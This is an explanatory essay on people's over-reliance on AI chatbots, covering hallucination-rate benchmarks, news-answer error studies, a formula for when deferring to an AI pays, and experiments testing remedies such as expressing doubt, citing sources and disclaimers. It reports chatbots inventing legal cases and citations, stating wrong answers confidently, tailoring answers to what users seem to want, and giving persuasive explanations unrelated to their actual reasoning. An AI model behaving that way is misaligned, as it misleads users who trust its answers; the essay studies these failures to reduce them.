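Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate in the table, yet more than half of its answers were wrong. It declined most of the questions, but its knowledge was so limited that its remaining answers were unreliable. Fable 5 gave wrong answers to the same share of all questions and right answers to four times as many. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A low rate is therefore no reason to trust the answers a model gives. A reader who takes Fable 5.2's 57% as the share of its answers that are false overestimates that share by a factor of more than four.

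Fable 5.1 shows how a model's greater willingness to answer can offset its gains in knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the model attempted 93.4% of the questions. Compared with Fable 5, it answered an additional 1.8% of the questions correctly and an additional 1.8% incorrectly. Its index score did not change, because a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds. Fable 5 would still be better for someone who needs a drug dose, because it gives fewer wrong answers.

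These shares are not error rates for everyday use. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that models had largely mastered when it cut the set to 3,000 for the current version, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Fable 5.2 would presumably make fewer errors on the questions people ordinarily ask. But those questions can be vague or rest on a false assumption, unlike the test questions, which are clear and have a single right answer.

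Models have improved quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that all but three models were wrong more often than right, and the best index score was 4.8. By September 2026, the best score on the same version of the test was 44. An error rate more than a few months old may describe systems that few people still use.

People don't take sides on the heating value of coal coke, so knowing that a chatbot is impartial doesn't help a user tell whether its answer is in the 12%.

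### Errors in answers about the news

Questions about the news are harder in a different way, because the right answer can change from day to day. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of AI answers to such questions. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Almost half of the answers had at least one significant issue, a third had serious sourcing problems, and a fifth had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information.

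The first figure is the most alarming, but it covers much more than false statements. The journalists also judged whether an answer gave enough context and separated opinion from fact, so an answer could fail even if everything in it was true. The figure of a fifth is closer to an error rate in the usual sense. Broadcasters also compete with chatbots for the same audience, which gives them some reason to judge strictly. Companies have replaced the underlying models several times since 2025, so the results are best read as a description of earlier systems.

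About 20% of the news answers contained a major inaccuracy. If people accepted these errors as readily as participants accepted wrong answers to puzzles, about 80% of the time, then about 16 news answers in 100 would have left them believing a major inaccuracy. They might not have been better informed without the chatbot, since people in the experiment by Luettgau and colleagues learned as much from a chatbot as from a search engine.

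### Why errors are hard to notice

People can reject a wrong answer only if something makes them doubt it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on this and describe two ways doubt can arise. A user may notice something odd in the answer, such as a contradiction or a conflict with what she knows. Or she may know that chatbots tend to get certain kinds of content wrong, such as citations or numbers, and be wary of such content even when it looks right.

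Errors are difficult to notice because right and wrong answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. A friend who half remembers a date will often hesitate or say "I think", but a chatbot may give no such signal, and the user may not be looking for one. Blanchard and colleagues note that people in a cooperative conversation seldom stop to assess whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a refund is trying to get her money back and may never check whether the answer is accurate.

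Invented sources make the problem worse because readers use citations to check claims, and many will assume that a cited claim can be checked or already has been. The six non-existent cases that the lawyers cited had names that looked like those of real cases. Real sources can mislead too. The dermatology physicians mostly gave up right answers when they thought a citation supported the system's wrong one.

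It is hard to know which content to distrust because a chatbot's reliability can differ between questions that look alike. If a colleague can name the capital of every African country, you can reasonably trust him on the capitals of Asia. The same inference is riskier with a language model, whose knowledge depends partly on how much people have written about a subject. The three recent models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried were often right about minor details in films, but all three failed on a question about the car that Monica drives. Reliability also differs by field. Jackson and colleagues found that models from three different companies led in the six fields they tested, so the model with the best overall score may not be the best for law or medicine.

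It is unknown whether people are more careful with error-prone kinds of content. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared an error-prone category with a safer one in the same experiment. Most studies also measure only whether people relied on an answer, so they can't distinguish a user who never doubted it from one who doubted it, checked badly and accepted it.

### Users' confidence and models' accuracy

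People's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often they are right, so that they are right about 80% of the time when they feel 80% sure. In the first puzzle experiment, people working alone overestimated their accuracy by about 20 points, and people using the chatbot overestimated theirs by about 26. The chatbot therefore added only modestly to the overconfidence people already had.

The effect was much larger in the film experiment with confidence ratings. Unpaid participants without the chatbot judged their accuracy well on the whole, but those with it overestimated theirs by about 66 points. Calibration, like an error rate, depends on the set of questions, so people who expect a chatbot to be right three times out of four may be correct about the questions they usually ask but far too optimistic about the obscure film details that the researchers chose.

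Users might judge individual answers better if the wording reflected the model's confidence. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. Models' internal confidence therefore seems to contain some information about their reliability that their usual wording doesn't reflect.

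User satisfaction is a poor substitute for calibration. In another experiment in the same review, participants researched cars with either a language model or a traditional search engine. They found the language model more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

### When deference pays

The follow rates from the puzzle experiment and an assumed error rate together give an estimate of what deference costs. Suppose that an AI is right with probability p. Its user follows it with probability r when it is right and with probability w when it is wrong. If she doesn't follow it, she gives her own answer, which is right with probability h. Then:

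final accuracy = p[r + (1 − r)h] + (1 − p)(1 − w)h

The first part covers questions on which the AI is right. She either follows it and is right, or rejects it and is right with probability h. The second part covers questions on which the AI is wrong, where she can be right only if she rejects its answer and knows better. Without the AI her accuracy would be h, and subtracting that leaves a simpler expression:

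change in accuracy = p × r(1 − h) − (1 − p) × wh

Suppose a person would be right with probability h on her own, the AI is right with probability p, and she follows its right advice at rate r and its wrong advice at rate w. The advice helps her only when she follows right advice and would otherwise have been wrong, and hurts her only when she follows wrong advice and would otherwise have been right. These effects balance when p equals wh / [wh + r(1 − h)], and using the AI improves her accuracy when p is above that threshold. If she followed right and wrong advice equally often, the threshold would equal h, so she should use the AI whenever it is more accurate than she is. If she follows right advice even slightly more often than wrong advice, the threshold is lower.

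In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, participants followed the AI's advice 92.7% of the time when it was right (r) and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong (w). Without the AI, they answered about 46% of questions correctly (h). At these rates, deferring improves accuracy if the AI is right more often than wh / (wh + r(1 − h)) = 0.367 / (0.367 + 0.501), or about 42% of the time. People who defer as those participants did would therefore benefit even from an AI slightly less accurate than themselves.

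With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the formula gives a final accuracy of about 92%, twice what the user would achieve alone. Even if she accepts four in five of the AI's errors, she loses just under two questions in 100 that she would have answered correctly herself. She loses more, nearly four in 100, by rejecting correct advice and then answering wrongly.

The result depends heavily on how much the user knows. The next table keeps the follow rates fixed and varies only her own accuracy.

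| User's accuracy alone | AI accuracy above which deference pays | User's accuracy with a 95% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 89% |
| 46% | 42% | 92% |
| 80% | 77% | 94% |
| 97% | 97% | 96% |

An expert who is right 97% of the time would do slightly worse with this AI than without it if she deferred as readily as the participants did. Real experts probably reject wrong advice more often, so the AI could be less accurate and still help them. But the example shows why deferring this readily can be sensible for a beginner and careless for a specialist.

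### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that users are equally likely to accept the AI's error whether or not they would have been right on their own. The experiment shows that this is not quite true. Participants opened the chat on about 53% of the puzzles, so the formula predicts that access to a wrong chatbot would lower their scores by 19 points and access to a right one would raise them by 26. Scores actually fell by 14 points and rose by 25. Wrong advice did less damage than predicted, probably because many people would have made the planted errors anyway. Using the actual changes, the threshold falls from 0.42 to about 0.36.

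The follow rates may also depend on the AI's accuracy. They were measured with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. People who used a much more accurate one for months might accept an even larger share of its errors, or they might learn where it fails.

A model's test score may overstate p for an ordinary user. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading models to identify a patient's illness and decide what to do about it. The participants did worse than the models alone, and no better than people using their usual resources. A test gives the model a complete description of the problem, but a worried person may leave out an important symptom.

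The formula counts only right answers, so being wrong and not knowing score the same. On a question the user could never have answered, h is zero, and following the AI can't lower her score. But it can give her a false belief where she would otherwise have had none, as happened to many participants in the film experiments.

Whether to copy a model's answers depends partly on how harmful a false belief would be. If a right answer gains one point and a false belief loses c points, copying gains points overall as long as the model gives more than c right answers for every wrong one. On the questions in the current AA-Omniscience test, Fable 5.2 gave about 6.6 right answers for each wrong one (79 / 12). Copying it would be a good policy in a pub quiz, where c is perhaps one, but a bad policy for a court brief, where a single invented case can do more harm than ten real ones do good. When the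 test began in November 2025, the leading model, Claude 4.1 Opus, gave fewer than 1.2 right answers for each wrong one, so copying it would barely have helped even in the quiz.

When someone relies on a chatbot's mistake, the losses can fall on the company that deployed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. Checking the correct information elsewhere on the same site would have exposed the error, but the tribunal did not treat that as an excuse.

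### Do rarer errors weaken checking?

As an AI improves, finding each of its errors takes more checking. A user who checks every answer finds, on average, one error per five checks if the AI is right 80% of the time, one per 20 at 95% and one per 100 at 99%. If each check takes two minutes, finding an error takes ten minutes at 80% accuracy and more than three hours at 99%. The user could reasonably check less, but would then miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

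If a more accurate AI leads someone to check its answers less, whether she accepts more errors in total depends on how careful she was to begin with. On average she accepts (1 − p) × w errors per question, where p is the AI's accuracy and w is the share of its errors she accepts. If someone who already accepts 80% of errors stopped checking altogether, w would rise only from 0.8 to 1, and any fall of more than a fifth in the AI's error rate would outweigh that. If a lawyer who catches nine errors in ten stopped checking, w would rise from 0.1 to 1, and the AI would have to make at most a tenth as many errors for her to be no worse off. The worry that better AI makes people complacent therefore applies mainly to careful professionals.

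The experiments give little direct evidence on whether people check less when errors are rare, because none of the studies of wrong chatbot answers compared the same people's checking at high and low error rates. The puzzle experiments suggest that people respond more to the errors they notice than to the actual number of errors. Without feedback, extra wrong advice did not noticeably reduce their confidence, whereas pay and feedback made them more critical. If most errors go unnoticed anyway, making them rarer may change people's habits less than the arithmetic alone would imply.

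Users' checking habits may also be rather fixed, as the all-or-nothing pattern in the study by Yazan and colleagues suggests. A user with such a habit will not gradually check less as the AI improves, though she may at some point stop checking entirely.

Relying on an AI may also, more slowly, erode the user's own knowledge. Someone who lets an AI do all her mental arithmetic may get worse at it, which lowers h. By the definition used here, she would then count as over-relying less, because when the advice was wrong, her own answer would seldom have been better. This would be so even though she would also be less able to notice an error or manage without the AI.

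### Which older findings carry over

The experiments on algorithm appreciation mostly used simple algorithms with good advice, and their general lesson was that people deferred too little. Part of that lesson still applies when an AI is much more accurate than its user. The user then loses a lot of accuracy by ignoring it, and the formula shows that this can be true even for someone who accepts most of its errors. The security professionals who discounted all advice in the study by Logg and colleagues would lose accuracy in the same way if they ignored a more accurate chatbot.

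People give more weight to advisers who seem competent. This finding carries over well to chatbots, since trust in AI and doubts about its competence predicted how people treated a chatbot's wrong answers. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err. That finding carries over only in part, because even people who received pay and feedback accepted more than half of the chatbot's errors.

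People gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm when the advice was only a number, but the label made little or no difference in most experiments where the adviser gave reasons. It may still matter when a system gives a verdict without reasons, such as a risk score or a suggested rating for a mammogram.

The finding that following the machine was usually wise is the one that carries over least to generative systems. An average of several hundred guesses about a man's weight is seldom wildly wrong, and someone who moves only a third of the way towards it limits the damage when it is. A chatbot can give an exact answer to one question and an invented one to the next, in the same tone, and often the user can only accept or reject the answer. How much users defer on average therefore matters less than whether they defer on the questions it answers correctly.

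The older algorithms also had a better claim to impartiality. A formula that averages guesses gives every user the same result, while a chatbot's answer can depend on how the user tells her story and what she seems to want to hear. A person who has correctly learned that forecasting models treat everyone alike may be wrong to expect the same of a chatbot.

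## Tests of ways to reduce over-reliance

A good remedy for over-reliance leads people to reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. Suppose an adviser gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a user follows 72 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. If a stern warning makes her half as likely to follow any answer, she will follow about 8 fewer wrong answers but also about 36 fewer right ones.

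| | Followed (before → after) | Not followed (before → after) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (80) | 72 → 36 | 8 → 44 |
| Advice wrong (20) | 16 → 8 | 4 → 12 |

The warning has halved the number of wrong answers she accepts, from 16 to 8, but she also rejects 36 right answers that she used to accept. If she is right half the time on her own, she gains four correct answers and loses 18. She trusts the adviser less but is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A better remedy would reduce the wrong answers she accepts by the same amount, but she would still accept almost all of the 72 right answers she accepted before.

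*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) uses "appropriate reliance" to mean following an AI when it is right and one's own judgment when it is not. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the concepts and metrics researchers use for this as fragmented. It calls for new ones for generative systems, whose users can do much more with an answer than accept or reject it.

### Admitting doubt

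One remedy is to have the chatbot begin doubtful answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...". The review by Blanchard and colleagues includes an experiment that tested this with an AI search engine for medical information. In it, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no questions, and the AI was wrong on four of them. People without the AI got 74% right, while people who saw its plain answers got 64%. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, accuracy rose to 73%. With impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but...", accuracy was 68%, which was not significantly better than with the plain answers.

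First-person doubt did well by the four-cell standard. It raised people's accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong without lowering it on those the AI got right, although the researchers had not planned this analysis. The AI also expressed doubt about some correct answers, so doubt that matched its errors more closely might have helped more. People who saw first-person doubt were also less willing to use the system, which is a drawback for its maker.

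Signals of doubt about parts of an answer have done worse. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares marking uncertainty on individual words, on the relations stated in an answer and on the answer as a whole. Marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Marks on relations led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

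Expressions of uncertainty depend on the model having some idea of when it is likely to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models could not yet express uncertainty reliably. If a model is confident in a wrong answer, instructing it to admit doubt does not help, and users may trust that answer more because they have seen the model hedge elsewhere.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

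In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of explanations and sources. They gave 308 Americans difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw eight answers from a fictional AI called Theta, half of them wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The last column of the table averages accuracy over right and wrong advice.

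| Added to the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased people's agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by only about five, so they did not lower overall accuracy. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

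The high agreement with wrong answers is partly due to how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer was usually the more plausible one, and many participants might have chosen it without advice. The experiment had no group that answered without the AI, so it can show how explanations and sources change agreement, but not how much harm the AI did.

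The best choice also depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was wrong half the time, which favours designs that make people sceptical. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, their accuracy would be about 65% with bare answers, 71% with sources, 75% with explanations and 77% with both. Explanations alone would beat sources alone once the AI was right more than about 75% of the time. Removing explanations from an accurate system to reduce over-reliance could therefore make its users less accurate.

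Sources helped even though most people did not open them. Participants clicked a link in only about a quarter of the answers that had links, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. Many of those who did not click may have taken the links as a sign of credibility. Participants were more confident after seeing wrong answers with sources than wrong answers without any support (5.43 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale).

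The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Invented or irrelevant sources might have had the opposite effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust although they barely supported the answer.

Kim and colleagues also noticed that three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered "yes" to a question about Brazil, but its explanation gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. The researchers did not assign the contradictions to questions at random, so differences between the questions may explain some of this gap.

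An explanation of this kind gives reasons for an answer but need not show how the model arrived at it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) warns that a readable and persuasive explanation can differ from the model's actual decision process and give users unjustified confidence. A user who checks whether the reasoning sounds sensible is judging how persuasive the explanation is. To find the error, she has to check the facts, for example by dividing 213 by 430.

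### Three remedies side by side

Bo and colleagues compared three remedies in one experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. Right and wrong advice on the logic questions were equally common. One group saw the plain advice, and each of the other three saw it with one change:

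- A disclaimer reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem.
- Red and pink highlighting marked the words the model had been less certain of when it generated them.
- An "implicit answer" gave the reasoning but left out the conclusion, so participants had to work it out.

The researchers counted only cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer, since otherwise there was no decision to make. These are the results for the logic questions.

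| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% |

All three groups followed wrong advice less often than the group with plain advice, but only the disclaimer came close to the ideal of achieving this without reducing the use of right advice. People who saw the highlighting also followed right advice less often, by 14 points, so much of its apparent benefit looks like general distrust. The implicit answer had a similar but smaller effect. Neither drop in the use of right advice was statistically significant, although with about 100 people per group the study could easily have missed a real one.

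None of the remedies clearly improved appropriate reliance in the jar task. If any move towards the advice counts as following it, participants given plain advice followed 91% of the advice that would have improved their estimate and 85% of the advice that would not. With the implicit answer, which left participants to do the last step of the calculation themselves, these figures fell to 67% and 57%. Some participants probably decided this step was not worth the effort.

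Bo and colleagues conclude that the remedies reduce over-reliance but generally fail to improve appropriate reliance. Their main measure divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio on the logic questions from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). That was the only significant improvement among 12 comparisons (three remedies, each tested on the logic questions and at three thresholds for the jars), so it may be due to chance. People can also score high on this measure by rejecting most advice. Someone who follows only 10% of right advice and 5% of wrong advice scores 2.0, higher than any group in the study.

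Some of the over-reliance in the logic task also did not lower accuracy, because Bo and colleagues count a switch from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance. Participants' first answers were right only 36% of the time. Final accuracy was 46% across all groups and did not differ significantly between them. It would have been 62% if participants had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it.

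Participants also judged their own decisions poorly. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than when they had chosen correctly. People who saw the highlighting found the advice less accurate and less helpful than people who saw plain advice did.

### General and specific warnings

The disclaimer's success is surprising because general warnings have a poor record. Blanchard and colleagues find that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they review. In one study, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. The warning Spearing and colleagues tested lowered trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article.

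Bo and colleagues' disclaimer may have worked better because it gave people instructions, and because they had just committed to an answer they could compare with the advice. It was also new to participants, who each saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed message would keep its effect, since people learn to ignore warnings that usually turn out to be unnecessary.

A general warning applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it can improve appropriate reliance only by prompting people to check. A specific warning can also show them what to check. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which reading about where an AI system tended to fail improved people's error checking and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task. For example, a lawyer who knows that a chatbot summarises contracts well but invents case citations can check the citations and spend less time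 on the rest.

Such warnings are harder to write for a general-purpose chatbot than for a system with a single job. The developer has to know where the model fails, and a list of those failures may be out of date once the next model is released.

### Answering before seeing the advice

In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone answered alone before seeing the AI's advice, including the group given no other remedy. The researchers included this step because participants who see a question and the AI's answer together may never engage with the question. They acknowledge that answering first can itself reduce over-reliance, because it forces people to think. Since every group did it, the experiment cannot show how much it helped.

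*Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that, in earlier research, such "cognitive forcing" may reduce over-reliance but require more effort. In the chatbot studies, the dermatology physicians, who answered first, resisted wrong advice more often than people in the first puzzle experiment, who could open the chat before attempting an answer. This is consistent with a benefit but only suggestive, because physicians answering medical questions differ in many other ways from the general public solving puzzles.

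People who answer first may also defend their answer against good advice, as the national security professionals seem to have done in the forecasting experiment. Answering first is also of little use to someone who has no idea what the answer is. If she wants to know whether a drug interacts with her medication, for example, a guess gives her nothing useful to compare the advice with.

### Telling people how accurate the system is

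In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of stating an automated fact-checker's accuracy. In their second study, 1,072 people read a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to a 50-year low. The fact-checker then corrected the claim, stating that gun ownership had not changed. Some participants read that the fact-checker was 97% accurate and others that it was 67% accurate.

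After the correction, people who read the higher figure believed the false claim less, by about half a point on a scale from −3 to 3. Their politics and views on gun control also had less influence on whether they kept believing it. People who favoured gun control, and so had some reason to like the claim, apparently found it harder to dismiss a correction from a source with a good record.

The correction was always right, so the experiment covers only the top row of the four-cell table. It shows that a high figure makes people more willing to accept good advice than a low one. A high figure might also make them more willing to accept one of the system's rare errors, but Amaddio and colleagues did not test that.

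### Remedies for perceived impartiality

None of the remedies so far targets the belief that an AI is impartial. They either remind people that the AI may be wrong or make its errors easier to find. They may still protect someone who believes the AI is impartial, since she can follow a link or notice a contradiction without giving up that belief. But links and contradictions are little help when every statement is accurate and the slant comes from what the answer emphasises or leaves out, as in GPT-4o's history summaries.

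Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tested a remedy that addresses that belief more directly. They asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts, for example about a favourite food or festival, while GPT-4o suggested how to continue. Some participants first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, such as how it ranked family, work and religion. The researchers made the chart by repeatedly asking GPT-4o 15 survey questions.

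The AI supplied 24% of the text in the group that saw the chart at the start and 36% in the group that never saw it. Most of the AI's suggestions had nothing to do with the values on the chart, so people were probably not just rejecting suggestions they disagreed with. They may have become more aware that the AI had a point of view, or more inclined to write the text themselves.

The evidence is weaker than this difference suggests. Participants who never saw the chart filled in a survey about their own values before writing, while the group with the large reduction filled it in afterwards. Answering the survey's 15 questions first may have made people readier to accept suggestions, so the chart may not explain the whole difference. Another group filled in the survey, saw the chart and then wrote. Comparing this group with the one that never saw the chart isolates the chart's effect, and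 the reduction in that comparison was smaller and not statistically significant. The main test also appears to count each person's two texts as independent observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Gao and colleagues did not ask participants whether they thought the AI was neutral, so the study cannot show that a change in this belief reduced their reliance. It does show that people used less of the AI's text, but this result cannot be scored on the four-cell table because a topic like a favourite festival has no right answer. Using less of the text may be good if the suggestions make everybody's writing alike, but unhelpful if the writer only needs a routine email, such as a request for two weeks' leave.

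### Does a warning about bias also warn of mistakes?

A warning about bias may not make people more alert to ordinary errors. Someone who learns that a chatbot leans to the left has a reason to question its account of rent control, but no obvious reason to check its arithmetic. She may even check its answers to non-political questions less carefully, because she believes the problem is limited to politics. Likewise, someone who knows that a chatbot invents citations may still think it is fair to both parties in a dispute.

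People do not always separate accuracy from impartiality. In the study by Amaddio and colleagues, participants rated a fact-checker with 97% accuracy as more reliable than one with 67%. They also rated it as less biased, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, although the accuracy figure gave no information about political slant and all participants had read that a nonpartisan group funded the system. They seem to have inferred that a source that is usually right must also be fair. The inference is reasonable, since a badly biased fact-checker would make more mistakes, but a system that is right 97% of the time could still make all its errors in one party's favour.

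If people also judge a system's accuracy by how biased they think it is, a warning about bias should make them think it is less reliable. The partisan warnings about ChatGPT reduced its influence, which fits that idea, but the experiment included no planted errors on neutral subjects. Adding a few, such as a false date or a wrong sum, would show whether people who expect bias also catch more of these mistakes.

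### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers can also change how a model answers instead of warning its users. OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the default behaviours in the first version included "Assume an objective point of view", "Don't try to change anyone's mind" and "Express uncertainty". The principles of the 2025 revision, as listed by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, still include objectivity and uncertainty, along with instructions not to be sycophantic and to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum.

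The principle on objectivity concerns taking sides, the one on uncertainty concerns mistakes, and the one on sycophancy concerns favouring the user. A model could follow any one of them and break the others. For example, it could treat both parties in a border dispute fairly but confidently give the wrong date for the treaty.

The principles are also not all equally binding. In Mowshowitz's list, objectivity is a user-level principle and expressing uncertainty is a guideline. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets users or developers override the defaults at both levels, because they will not suit every user and context. A campaign group could therefore use an OpenAI model to build a chatbot that argues for one side, and a company could ask for answers without hedging. Someone who has learned that ChatGPT tries to be objective can't assume the same of every product that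 uses its model.

The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and only tests can show how far a model achieves it. OpenAI presents the document as one part of its safety strategy and says that model behaviour alone can't remove every risk. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* described a broader purpose, which is to provide a clear public framework for how increasingly capable and widely used systems should behave.

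### Neutral manner and unearned authority

There are good reasons to want a chatbot to be balanced. People who ask about abortion or immigration may want help thinking rather than a verdict, and an even-handed answer leaves the decision to them. If a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users argued for its own opinions, it could also move many of them in the same direction. Fisher and colleagues found that a short conversation with either of their two partisan versions of GPT-3.5 shifted people's budgets.

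An even tone can make an answer seem more authoritative than it is. A reader who sees both sides of an argument set out calmly may conclude that the writer has considered everything and got the facts right.

Two of the experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether a neutral assistant reduces over-reliance. In Yazan and colleagues' study, people were less likely to accept errors from the neutral chatbot than from the warm one, but "neutral" there meant unemotional, and the questions were factual, with no sides to balance. In *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust*, people did better with a partisan assistant than with a neutral one. This fits the worry about unearned authority, although the assistants also differed in what they wrote.

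To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to present the same claims, some true and some false, in a balanced answer and in an openly one-sided one, then count how many true and false claims people accept. It should also include a balanced answer that admits doubt about particular claims. For example, a chatbot could set out the landlord's case and the tenant's case equally well and add that it is unsure whether the law it cites is still in force.
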